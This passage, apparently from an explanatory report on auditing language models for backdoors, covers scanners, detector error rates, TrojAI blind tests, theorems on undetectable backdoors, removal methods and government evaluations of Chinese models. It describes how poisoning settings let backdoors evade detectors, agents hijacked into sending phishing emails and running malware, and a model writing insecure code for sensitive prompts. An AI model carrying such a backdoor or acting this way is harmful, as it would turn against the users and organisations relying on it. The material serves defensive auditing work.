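That 25% was the most the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature would have caught only a quarter of the samples with the trigger and scored 0.40. The bigger obstacle for an auditor is that Kumar chose the best feature by checking which samples contained the trigger. Without those labels, an auditor would have to examine thousands of features. The study also covers only one small model and one backdoor.

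### Scanning adapters

An adapter is already a set of changes to a base model, so an auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to isolate the changes. Backdoors can still be hard to detect from the adapter's weights. Bulut's reviewer found none of 48 backdoored adapters by examining their weights, but found 41 by comparing outputs.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) tested two kinds of scanner for backdoored adapters. The adapters turned a small Qwen model into a filter for malicious prompts, and the backdoored ones let any prompt through if it contained the trigger. The behavioural scanner puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts, then measures how often the prompts get through on average and whether one phrase works much better than the others. The weight scanner measures how unevenly the adapter's changes are spread over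 the parts of the model.

On 34 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both scanners could separate the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly, but the behavioural scanner did so only when its test phrases shared words with the trigger. With unrelated phrases, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and raised no false alarms.

The behavioural scanner's thresholds also worked on a 7B Qwen model and a 1B Llama model. The weight scanner's AUROC fell from 100% to 65% on the 7B model, where random variation between training runs affected the weights more than the poison did. On the Llama model, a different weight statistic separated the adapters perfectly, but there were only six, and Lelle chose the statistic after seeing the results.

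Weight thresholds also depend on an adapter's rank, which limits how complex its changes to the model can be. A threshold set for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The adapter's files list its rank, so a scanner can use a separate threshold for each rank and base model if somebody has trained enough clean adapters to set it.

The behavioural scanner also has a weakness. When Lelle used a trigger made of common English words, no phrase on the standard list stood out.

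### Where comparison fails

Some models have no published base, because the developer trained them from scratch or released only the final version. Tanveer built a scanner that can work without one. It tries rare tokens as triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks whether the model's output contains an attempt to run a program or download a file. Of five backdoored models, it labelled four "backdoored" and one "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", because rare tokens cause unusual activity in clean models too. Only the "backdoored" label was therefore useful to an auditor. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on these same models.

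If the base contains the backdoor, subtraction cancels it out. This would happen with Hu and colleagues' poisoned pretraining documents, since the base and every model made from it would share the backdoor. An auditor who compared them would find only the later fine-tuning, so the base needs its own audit, with methods that don't rely on a reference.

Heavy but legitimate fine-tuning can hide an attacker's edit. In the example with 12,000 rows, suppose fine-tuning had changed each row by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker's changes of size 3 would then be two standard deviations above average, and if the sizes followed a bell curve, about 270 harmless rows would have changed at least as much. Publishers can help by releasing the checkpoint from each stage, so that auditors can compare one stage at a time.

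The last problem is that the model card, the description that accompanies a download, may be false. As Lelle notes, the uploader writes it. If the card names an unrelated model as the base, the comparison will show large differences everywhere, and the auditor will notice. But an uploader can also publish a poisoned "base" first and then a lightly modified version of it, in which case the comparison will show only a small difference that looks innocent. The auditor should therefore trace the model back to a release from a publisher unconnected with the uploader.

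A false description of the changes can hide a backdoor just as effectively. When Bulut's brief described the switch to a different web host as intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models. If a company copies its brief from the model card, an attacker can put the false description there.

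## How much a clean audit result proves

An audit that finds nothing should make a buyer more confident. How much more depends on how often the audit misses backdoors, how often it raises false alarms, and how common backdoors are. Zeng and colleagues measured both error rates for their detector of Lazarus edits. It caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

### What a flag and a pass are worth

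Suppose somebody runs this detector on a million models. The table shows the results if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and if one in ten does.

| | One in 1,000 | One in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 914 | 91,400 |
| Clean models | 999,000 | 900,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 96,903 | 87,300 |
| Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | 0.9% | 51% |
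| Chance that a cleared model has a backdoor | about 1 in 10,500 | about 1 in 95 |

In the first case there are 106 false alarms for every real detection, so a flag is only a reason to look further. A chance of 1 in 10,500 for a cleared model sounds reassuring, but most of that comes from the starting assumption, since the chance was only 1 in 1,000 before the test. The test's own contribution is easier to see in odds:

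odds after a pass = odds before × (share of backdoored models missed) / (share of clean models cleared)

Here the fraction is 0.086/0.903, so a pass divides the odds by about 10.5, whatever they were before.

Nobody knows the true starting odds, because attackers don't announce their work and a survey with today's detectors would count only the backdoors those detectors can find. The odds differ between a well-known developer's own release and an anonymous copy of it. An auditor can therefore give the factor of 10.5 with more confidence than any final probability, and let the buyer supply the starting odds.

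The detector missed three of 35 edited models, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 23%. A pass might therefore divide the odds that a model was edited by as little as 4 or as much as 50.

A bigger problem is that these rates apply only to Lazarus edits. Suppose half of all backdoors are of another kind, which the detector flags no more often than it flags clean models. The detector then misses about 49% of backdoored models overall, and a pass cuts the odds that a model is backdoored by less than half.

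### Detectors tested on typical backdoors

A detector can also fail on the kind of backdoor it was built for if the attacker trains the model a little differently. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, using three detectors that did well on a standard test set. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger by gradient descent. The third, a "meta classifier", learns from examples to tell backdoored models from clean ones using simple statistics of their weights. The table shows the percentage of models each detector classified correctly on the standard set, which had 70 clean and 70 backdoored models.

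| Detector | Clean models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96 | 81 |
| DBS | 83 | 69 |
| Meta classifier | 100 | 69 |

The researchers then planted their own backdoors and varied how intensely the model learned from the poisoned examples by changing the share of poisoned data, the learning rate and the length of training. "Moderate" training used typical settings. "Conservative" training used a smaller share of poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the trigger worked well enough. "Aggressive" training used a higher learning rate and continued far longer than necessary. All the models stayed accurate on ordinary inputs, and the triggers worked at least 74% of the time.

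Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. In 12 of them, conservative and aggressive training made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the worst case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. That count may understate the problem, because the detector PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained models on one dataset, so its detection rate could hardly fall further.

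The two gradient-based detectors fail for different reasons after conservative and aggressive training. Yan and colleagues examined the loss, which should be low at the true trigger. After conservative training it was about 5.0 there, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could reach the right trigger without flagging it. After aggressive training, the loss was low at the trigger but nearly flat for a long way around it, so the search had no slope to follow.

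The meta classifier failed on aggressively trained models because their weights had moved much further than those of any model it was trained on. The larger change didn't make these models easier to detect, because the classifier had learned to recognize typical backdoored models and these looked different.

All of these backdoors were in classifiers built on one older language model, RoBERTa, so the percentages don't apply to models that write text, though the lesson about testing probably does. Researchers who build a detector usually plant the test backdoors themselves, with settings that make the trigger work quickly and reliably. An attacker has to train the model only once and may accept a less reliable trigger that is harder to detect. This caution also applies to the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), whose developers planted nearly all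 the test backdoors themselves.

False-alarm rates have the same weakness. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* includes a detector whose developers had measured false alarms only on clean models trained in one way. When they tried it on clean models trained at a quarter of the learning rate, it flagged two of them. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms without losing any real detections. A buyer should ask whether the developers of other detectors have also checked for false alarms on clean models trained in different ways.

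### What TrojAI learned from blind tests

Finding backdoors that somebody else planted is a much harder test. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, organised tests like this from 2020 in a programme called TrojAI ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks from recognising traffic signs to spotting malware. Research teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them without network access on models the teams had never seen.

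Language models came late in the programme. In a round that began in April 2024, four teams perfectly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones (an AUROC of 100%). But the test set had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, catching all six is consistent with a true detection rate of 61%. The backdoors were also easy to find, because the trigger and payload were both fixed texts and the models tended to write out the rest of the trigger when given its first word.

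The testers left some models out of that round because the models' triggers worked less than 95% of the time. When they later ran the four winning detectors on 12 of these models, the results varied widely and at worst were no better than guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be good enough for an attacker whose trigger will come up many times. Unreliable backdoors aren't always much harder to find, though. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector lost less than five points of AUROC on much less reliable backdoors.

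In the next language-model round, in October 2024, the testers used payloads with no fixed wording. One backdoored model answered the user's question correctly, then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. On 136 test models, every detector scored below 60%, little better than guessing. The law firm's summariser has more in common with these models than with those in the April round. The programme ended before the scanners of 2026 appeared, so it did not test them.

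Reese and colleagues also found that detectors tended to fit the round they were built for. Several that did well in one image round did badly in the next. Most detectors worked across well-known model designs but were sensitive to learning rate and length of training, as Yan and colleagues also found. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

False alarms were a problem throughout. Some clean models had what the testers call natural Trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like a planted backdoor, so a buyer may want to know about them, but an auditor who reports them as sabotage wrongly accuses the publisher.

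The programme's first scoring rule penalised confident mistakes heavily, and one team got the best score of a round with a detector that output only 0 or 0.92. Another of the team's submissions separated clean from backdoored models better, with an AUROC of 99.2% against 95.8%, but scored worse. The organisers later made AUROC the main measure. It avoids that problem but doesn't give the miss and false-alarm rates at any particular threshold, and a buyer needs both to work out how much a pass proves.

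TrojAI didn't cover speech models or agents built on language models, and its largest models had 9 billion parameters.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better detectors and fairer tests would help with all of this, but some backdoors are beyond any feasible test. Goldwasser and colleagues, who imagined the bank with the backdoored loan classifier, define a backdoor as a way of training a model that also produces a secret key, bk. For a classifier h that answers +1 or −1, the key holder can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

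h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly.

Their black-box theorem covers auditors who can only send inputs and read the answers. If one-way functions exist, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no such auditor can feasibly detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist.

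The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its answer. Finding a triggered input by trial would mean forging a signature, so even a billion queries would hardly help. But an auditor who opens the model file might notice the part that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it.

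A second theorem covers auditors who can see everything, but only for a few simple kinds of network. The main one classifies inputs with

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

where sgn keeps only the sign of the sum. Training sets the weights wᵢ, while the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and never change. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses every cosine and so the answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. An auditor with all the weights and all the training data still couldn't detect the backdoor. There is one weakness, which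 is that anyone who sees a triggered input next to its original can subtract one from the other and obtain the key.

The black-box theorem rules out a general test that can certify any classifier from any supplier through queries alone. Neither theorem shows that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable. Training changes all the layers of a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights would survive it. They also think that backdoors planted with poisoned data are probably detectable in principle, because statistical defences against them already exist.

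*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) brings the theory closer to practice with an attack that hides a sparse secret pattern under random noise in a classifier's weights. Finding the pattern without the key would require solving a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, couldn't reliably distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with similar noise. An auditor with the original file would still see that the weights had changed.

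### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may not need to detect a backdoor to be rid of it. Fine-tuning is the obvious thing to try, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it can fail completely. Anyone can rebuild a neural network as a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent can't change at all, because every gradient is zero. (A buyer would presumably notice that the model never learned anything.)

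One proposed defense runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to an input, the original and changed inputs get nearly the same answer and the backdoor stops working. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change, and too much noise also ruins the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

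Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that for some tasks a user can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it and without seeing the model's parameters. Their methods draw on an older idea called random self-reducibility. Suppose the correct answers follow a rule f for which

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r, and the inputs are numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Instead of asking the model about x, the user picks a random r, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts. Each question by itself is a completely random input, so the attacker can't get a trigger into it. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x is a trigger. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer makes errors rarer still.

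This works because of a property of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. Nobody knows a rule like this for contract summaries, but the law firm can still borrow the idea. Software could replace every party's name with a random invented one before the model reads the contract, then restore the real names afterwards. The model would then never see the leasing company's name. There is no proof that this would work, and a backdoor could also respond to the company's address or its standard clauses.

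Some TrojAI teams worked on removal too. One method, selective amnesia, retrains a classifier on random labels until it forgets both its task and any backdoor, then teaches it the task again from a small set of correct examples. The programme scored such methods by

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate / original rate) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A method that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76% scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. That is a good score, but the trigger still works about one time in eleven. Only someone who knows the trigger can calculate the score, and Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

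### How to word a finding

No auditor can support the claim that a model contains no backdoor. A useful finding describes the auditor's tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The following example, with results invented for illustration, shows what a finding for the law firm might contain.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Artefact | The 4-bit file with the stated hash, loaded with the settings used on the office computers |
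| Access | Outputs only |
| Triggers | The names of 500 counterparties, one at a time, in ten contracts each |
| Payload | Leaving out the termination penalty |
| Result | Two names had three omissions in ten contracts; in 100 further contracts each, both were at the usual rate of 3% |
| Sensitivity | About a 95% chance of noticing a name that causes omissions half the time, but only 32% for one that causes them a fifth of the time |
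| Not tested | Pairs of names, future dates, rare strings and writing styles; wrong amounts and other payloads; the full-precision file and any later version |

The sensitivity row assumes that the auditor retests any name with at least three omissions. A clean summariser would produce one or two such names out of 500 by chance, so the two in the example are no cause for alarm. A one-sentence version could read, "We found no sign that any of the 500 listed names makes this file omit the termination penalty in half or more of its summaries."

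If the auditor used an automated detector, the finding should also include its miss and false-alarm rates, the number of models used to measure them, and who planted the backdoors. If the detector tries out phrases, the finding should list them because, as Lelle points out, what the detector catches depends on which phrases it tries. A detector that looks only at weights can show that something is unusual but not what the model responds to, so the auditor should report only "unusual weights" until somebody finds a trigger.

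An auditor who finds a backdoor can word that finding much more firmly than a clean result. The auditor should report the trigger, the payload, and how often the payload appears with and without the trigger, both in the suspect model and in a clean control if there is one. The auditor should leave open who planted the backdoor, or whether anybody did, unless there is separate evidence.

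## What model hubs, buyers and government evaluators check

Few buyers commission an audit like the law firm's before adopting a model. Most rely on checks that take a few minutes or that somebody else has already done, and these checks test for different things.

| Check | Question it answers | Could it reveal a trigger in the parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard score | How well does the model do ordinary tasks? | Only if the test items contain the trigger and the payload changes the score |
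| Model card | What has the publisher disclosed? | No |
| Hub scanner | Will the file run malicious code when it loads? | No |
| Red-teaming | Can hostile prompts make the model misbehave? | Only by luck |
| Licence | Who may use the model, and on what terms? | No |
| Origin | Who made the model, and from which base? | Not directly |

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails. Testers usually try prompts that a hostile user might write, which would contain an attacker's trigger only by chance. Knowing a model's origin helps indirectly, because an auditor who has the true base model can look for what the publisher changed.

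### What hub scanners look for

Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving data that can also contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time an uploader changes something, according to its *Malware Scanning*. The site also displays results from outside companies' scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner looks for malicious code in model files and tries to limit false alarms, since code in these files isn't always malicious. Protect AI's scanner catches exploits in pickle files and in another format, Keras, according to the same document.

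The security company Trail of Bits built a scanner that lets a pickle file load only code from an approved list (*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). In the company's test, it caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. The company made the malicious files itself by inserting payloads into clean ones, but an approved list should also block code that nobody has seen before.

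None of this helps against a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor contains no code. The SilentCall agents would pass all of these scans. A buyer who sees a clean scan result beside a download can easily mistake it for evidence that the model behaves safely.

### What government evaluators tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates Chinese models for the federal government. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025.

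NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In security tests using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that evaluators had planted to divert them from their tasks. NIST calls this agent hijacking, another name for indirect prompt injection.

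In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A backdoor could cause the same actions, but the evaluators supplied the malicious instructions, so the test measured how readily an agent obeys them. CAISI could reuse the simulation to look for backdoors by leaving out those instructions and varying details of the setting, such as the date and the company. If an agent still sent a phishing email, the cause would need to be investigated.

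NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, covers a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI measured the model's ability in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, its political censorship, and its downloads. The censorship test is the closest to a search for a trigger, because the evaluators asked questions in four languages. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. An English-only test would have missed most of this. But the evaluators already knew what behaviour to look for and had good reason to suspect that language mattered.

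Neither set of findings includes a search for backdoors. CAISI's duties include assessing security vulnerabilities in foreign models, which would cover backdoors, and it may have done unpublished work on them.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly evaluated how useful a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, would be to a hacker. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 typically reached the 17th step, TechInformed reports. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the 11th, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations, according to NIST. These results concern what a user can get the model to do, whereas a backdoor acts against the user. The UK institute has studied hidden behaviour in its sandbagging game, but with models that researchers had prepared for the purpose.

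A good result on hijacking and jailbreak tests is not evidence that a model has no backdoor. NIST found that GLM-5.2 might resist both attacks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. A model could resist both and still have a backdoor, since an attacker has good reason to leave the model's ordinary defences intact.

NIST does treat backdoors as a separate danger in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2. Its mitigations for backdoor poisoning fall into three groups: cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, and inspecting or repairing the finished model. A buyer can rarely do the first, because it requires the data. For generative models, the taxonomy also recommends designing applications on the assumption that an attacker may control the model's output. That is probably its most useful advice for a buyer, who can follow it without finding anything.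 An agent that can't reach the internet can't upload a password, whatever its trigger. (The law firm would gain less, because its summariser needs no special permissions to leave out a sentence.)

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It focused on where the models come from, how their developers train them and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

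Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. It also reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one of which summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If a trigger occurred in one out of every 10,000 of these, it would appear about 25 times a day. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, and told House committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months.

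Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairs of that committee and the China committee warn that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. A buyer of such a product can't compare its model with the base model, or may compare it with the wrong one.

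These facts show how much damage a backdoor in a popular model could do, not that any of the models has one. The report's security evidence mostly concerns other problems:

- US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of copying American models by training on their outputs. The advisory behind this, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is about theft of abilities.
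- An attacker who breached South Korean banks reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The model was the attacker's tool, and the banks needn't have been using it at all.
- Someone retrained Zhipu's newest model for an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This shows how cheaply a third party can alter a model's behaviour, which is a reason to be careful with anyone's modified copy.
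- Some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This is the item that most resembles a backdoor.

In August 2026, Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). This is weak evidence that there are none, because few people have looked and the available methods miss a lot.

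People also suspect backdoors before there is proof. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) concerns an incident in which a Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, and many people wondered about a backdoor. An injected instruction or an agent's mistake could also cause such an upload. Check Point replayed the moment 64 times, a sensible first step because it shows whether the behaviour recurs. To identify a trigger, an investigator would also have to change one detail of the input at a time.

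### Whether the recommendations would help

The House report makes 12 recommendations. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

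The records of origin would help auditors most, because they would show which base model to compare the weights against. Systematic evaluation would help if it included searches for triggers, but CAISI's published findings so far include none. A ban would protect against a dishonest Chinese publisher, but not against poisoned web pages, which can end up in any country's training data, or a poisoned adapter for an American model.

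Defenders of open models stress the benefits a ban would remove. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that industries of all kinds benefit from them, including through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In July, before the House report, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, had accepted that modified versions are hard to trace but argued that open weights let more people examine a model and find its flaws (Xinhua, 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*).

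Many of the signatories make money from open models, but their argument is sound about backdoors. Scanning a model's internals or comparing its weights requires the model files, which for a closed model are available only to the developer and anyone it gives access. Open weights let outsiders run these checks, but an open model may still not have been audited.

Further training is a less convincing remedy for backdoors than for censorship, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether training has removed the backdoor, and often it hasn't. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Rest of World that developers can train censorship out of a Chinese model and label the products built on it. That may well work for censorship, since anyone can test for it by asking about a banned subject. Just Security's writer favours a course between a ban and neglect, in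 which the government gathers evidence about the risks.

### Less secure code for sensitive subjects

The best-known research on politically sensitive prompts is CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1, published in November 2025. The company's researchers gave the model programming tasks in ten security categories, according to Cyber Security News, and put details unrelated to the code in the system prompt. They rated each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), TechRadar reports.

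For prompts about an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of vulnerable answers rose from 19% to 27.2%, or about 20 more of the 250 answers for each prompt variation. Press reports describe increases of up to 50%, but these are relative to the normal rate, so a 50% increase would raise the share from 19% to about 28.5%, not 69%.

In one request, the researchers asked for code to handle PayPal payments and said it was for a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote passwords or other secrets directly into the code and handled users' data insecurely. It described the program as following PayPal's best practices, though the code wasn't valid PHP, the programming language requested. CrowdStrike found that the model wrote a secure program without the line about Tibet.

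This behaviour fits most of the definition of a backdoor, but there is no evidence that anyone chose the condition. FDD, a Washington think tank, raises the possibility of intent in the title of *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). CrowdStrike, quoted in Lawfare, offers the more innocent explanation that training the model to support the party line may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so to give worse answers when they appear. CrowdStrike also notes that other models may react similarly to different words.

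The numbers fit the innocent explanation better. If the Tibet prompt were a backdoor trigger, its attack success rate would be 27.2% and its false activation rate 19%, whereas the SilentCall backdoors fired on over 99% of triggered prompts and at most 0.6% of others. A saboteur would also want the code to run, because users rewrite programs that fail immediately. But a badly planted topic backdoor might look just as weak, so the study doesn't rule out intent. Training records would be much better evidence. If they contained the same tasks twice, with secure code normally and insecure code whenever Tibet was mentioned, that would be hard to explain as an accident.

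A later study found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one (Arghire, 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*). Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. This too is a relative increase, which would turn a rate of 20% into about 24%. A company that works for the US government has reason to avoid the model for security-sensitive code, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

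### What to ask a supplier for

A buyer can make demands only of a company it deals with. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one, and most people who download a free model are in the same position. The law firm could still put requirements in its contract with whoever adapts, hosts or supports its summariser.

| Request | What it allows | What suppliers provide now |
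|---|---|---|
| The declared base, identified by file hash | Comparison of weights | Often a name on the model card, but Anysphere's case shows that a product's base can stay hidden |
| Signed files | Proof of who released them | Hugging Face lets uploaders sign changes |
| Training-data records | A search for poisoned examples | Varies widely, and often very little |
| A clean control | Separating a backdoor from the normal effects of fine-tuning | Not a standard part of a release |
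| White-box access for an auditor | Internal scans and probes | Automatic with open weights; a matter for negotiation with hosted models |
| Notice of every update | A new audit before the change goes live | Depends on the contract; a downloaded file changes only if the buyer replaces it |

The data records are the biggest gap. NVIDIA's model card for Kimi K2 Thinking, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists both the collection and labelling methods for the developer's training data as "Undisclosed". The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, so a buyer who values an audit more than the highest score can choose one of those.

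A clean control is realistic only for some models. A supplier that fine-tuned a public base model can repeat the fine-tuning without the data from outside contractors, at roughly the cost of the first run. Nobody will retrain a large model from scratch for one customer, so the buyer of such a model should ask for the checkpoint from each stage of training instead. Because a dishonest supplier could provide a control with the same backdoor, the buyer should also ask for the training recipe and have someone else run it if the stakes justify the expense.

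The contract's terms on updates should cover the system prompt, the compression format and the loading options as well as the weights, because changing any of them can activate a backdoor that earlier tests missed. Two weeks' notice would give the firm time to generate 1,000 new summaries and have one person check them all.
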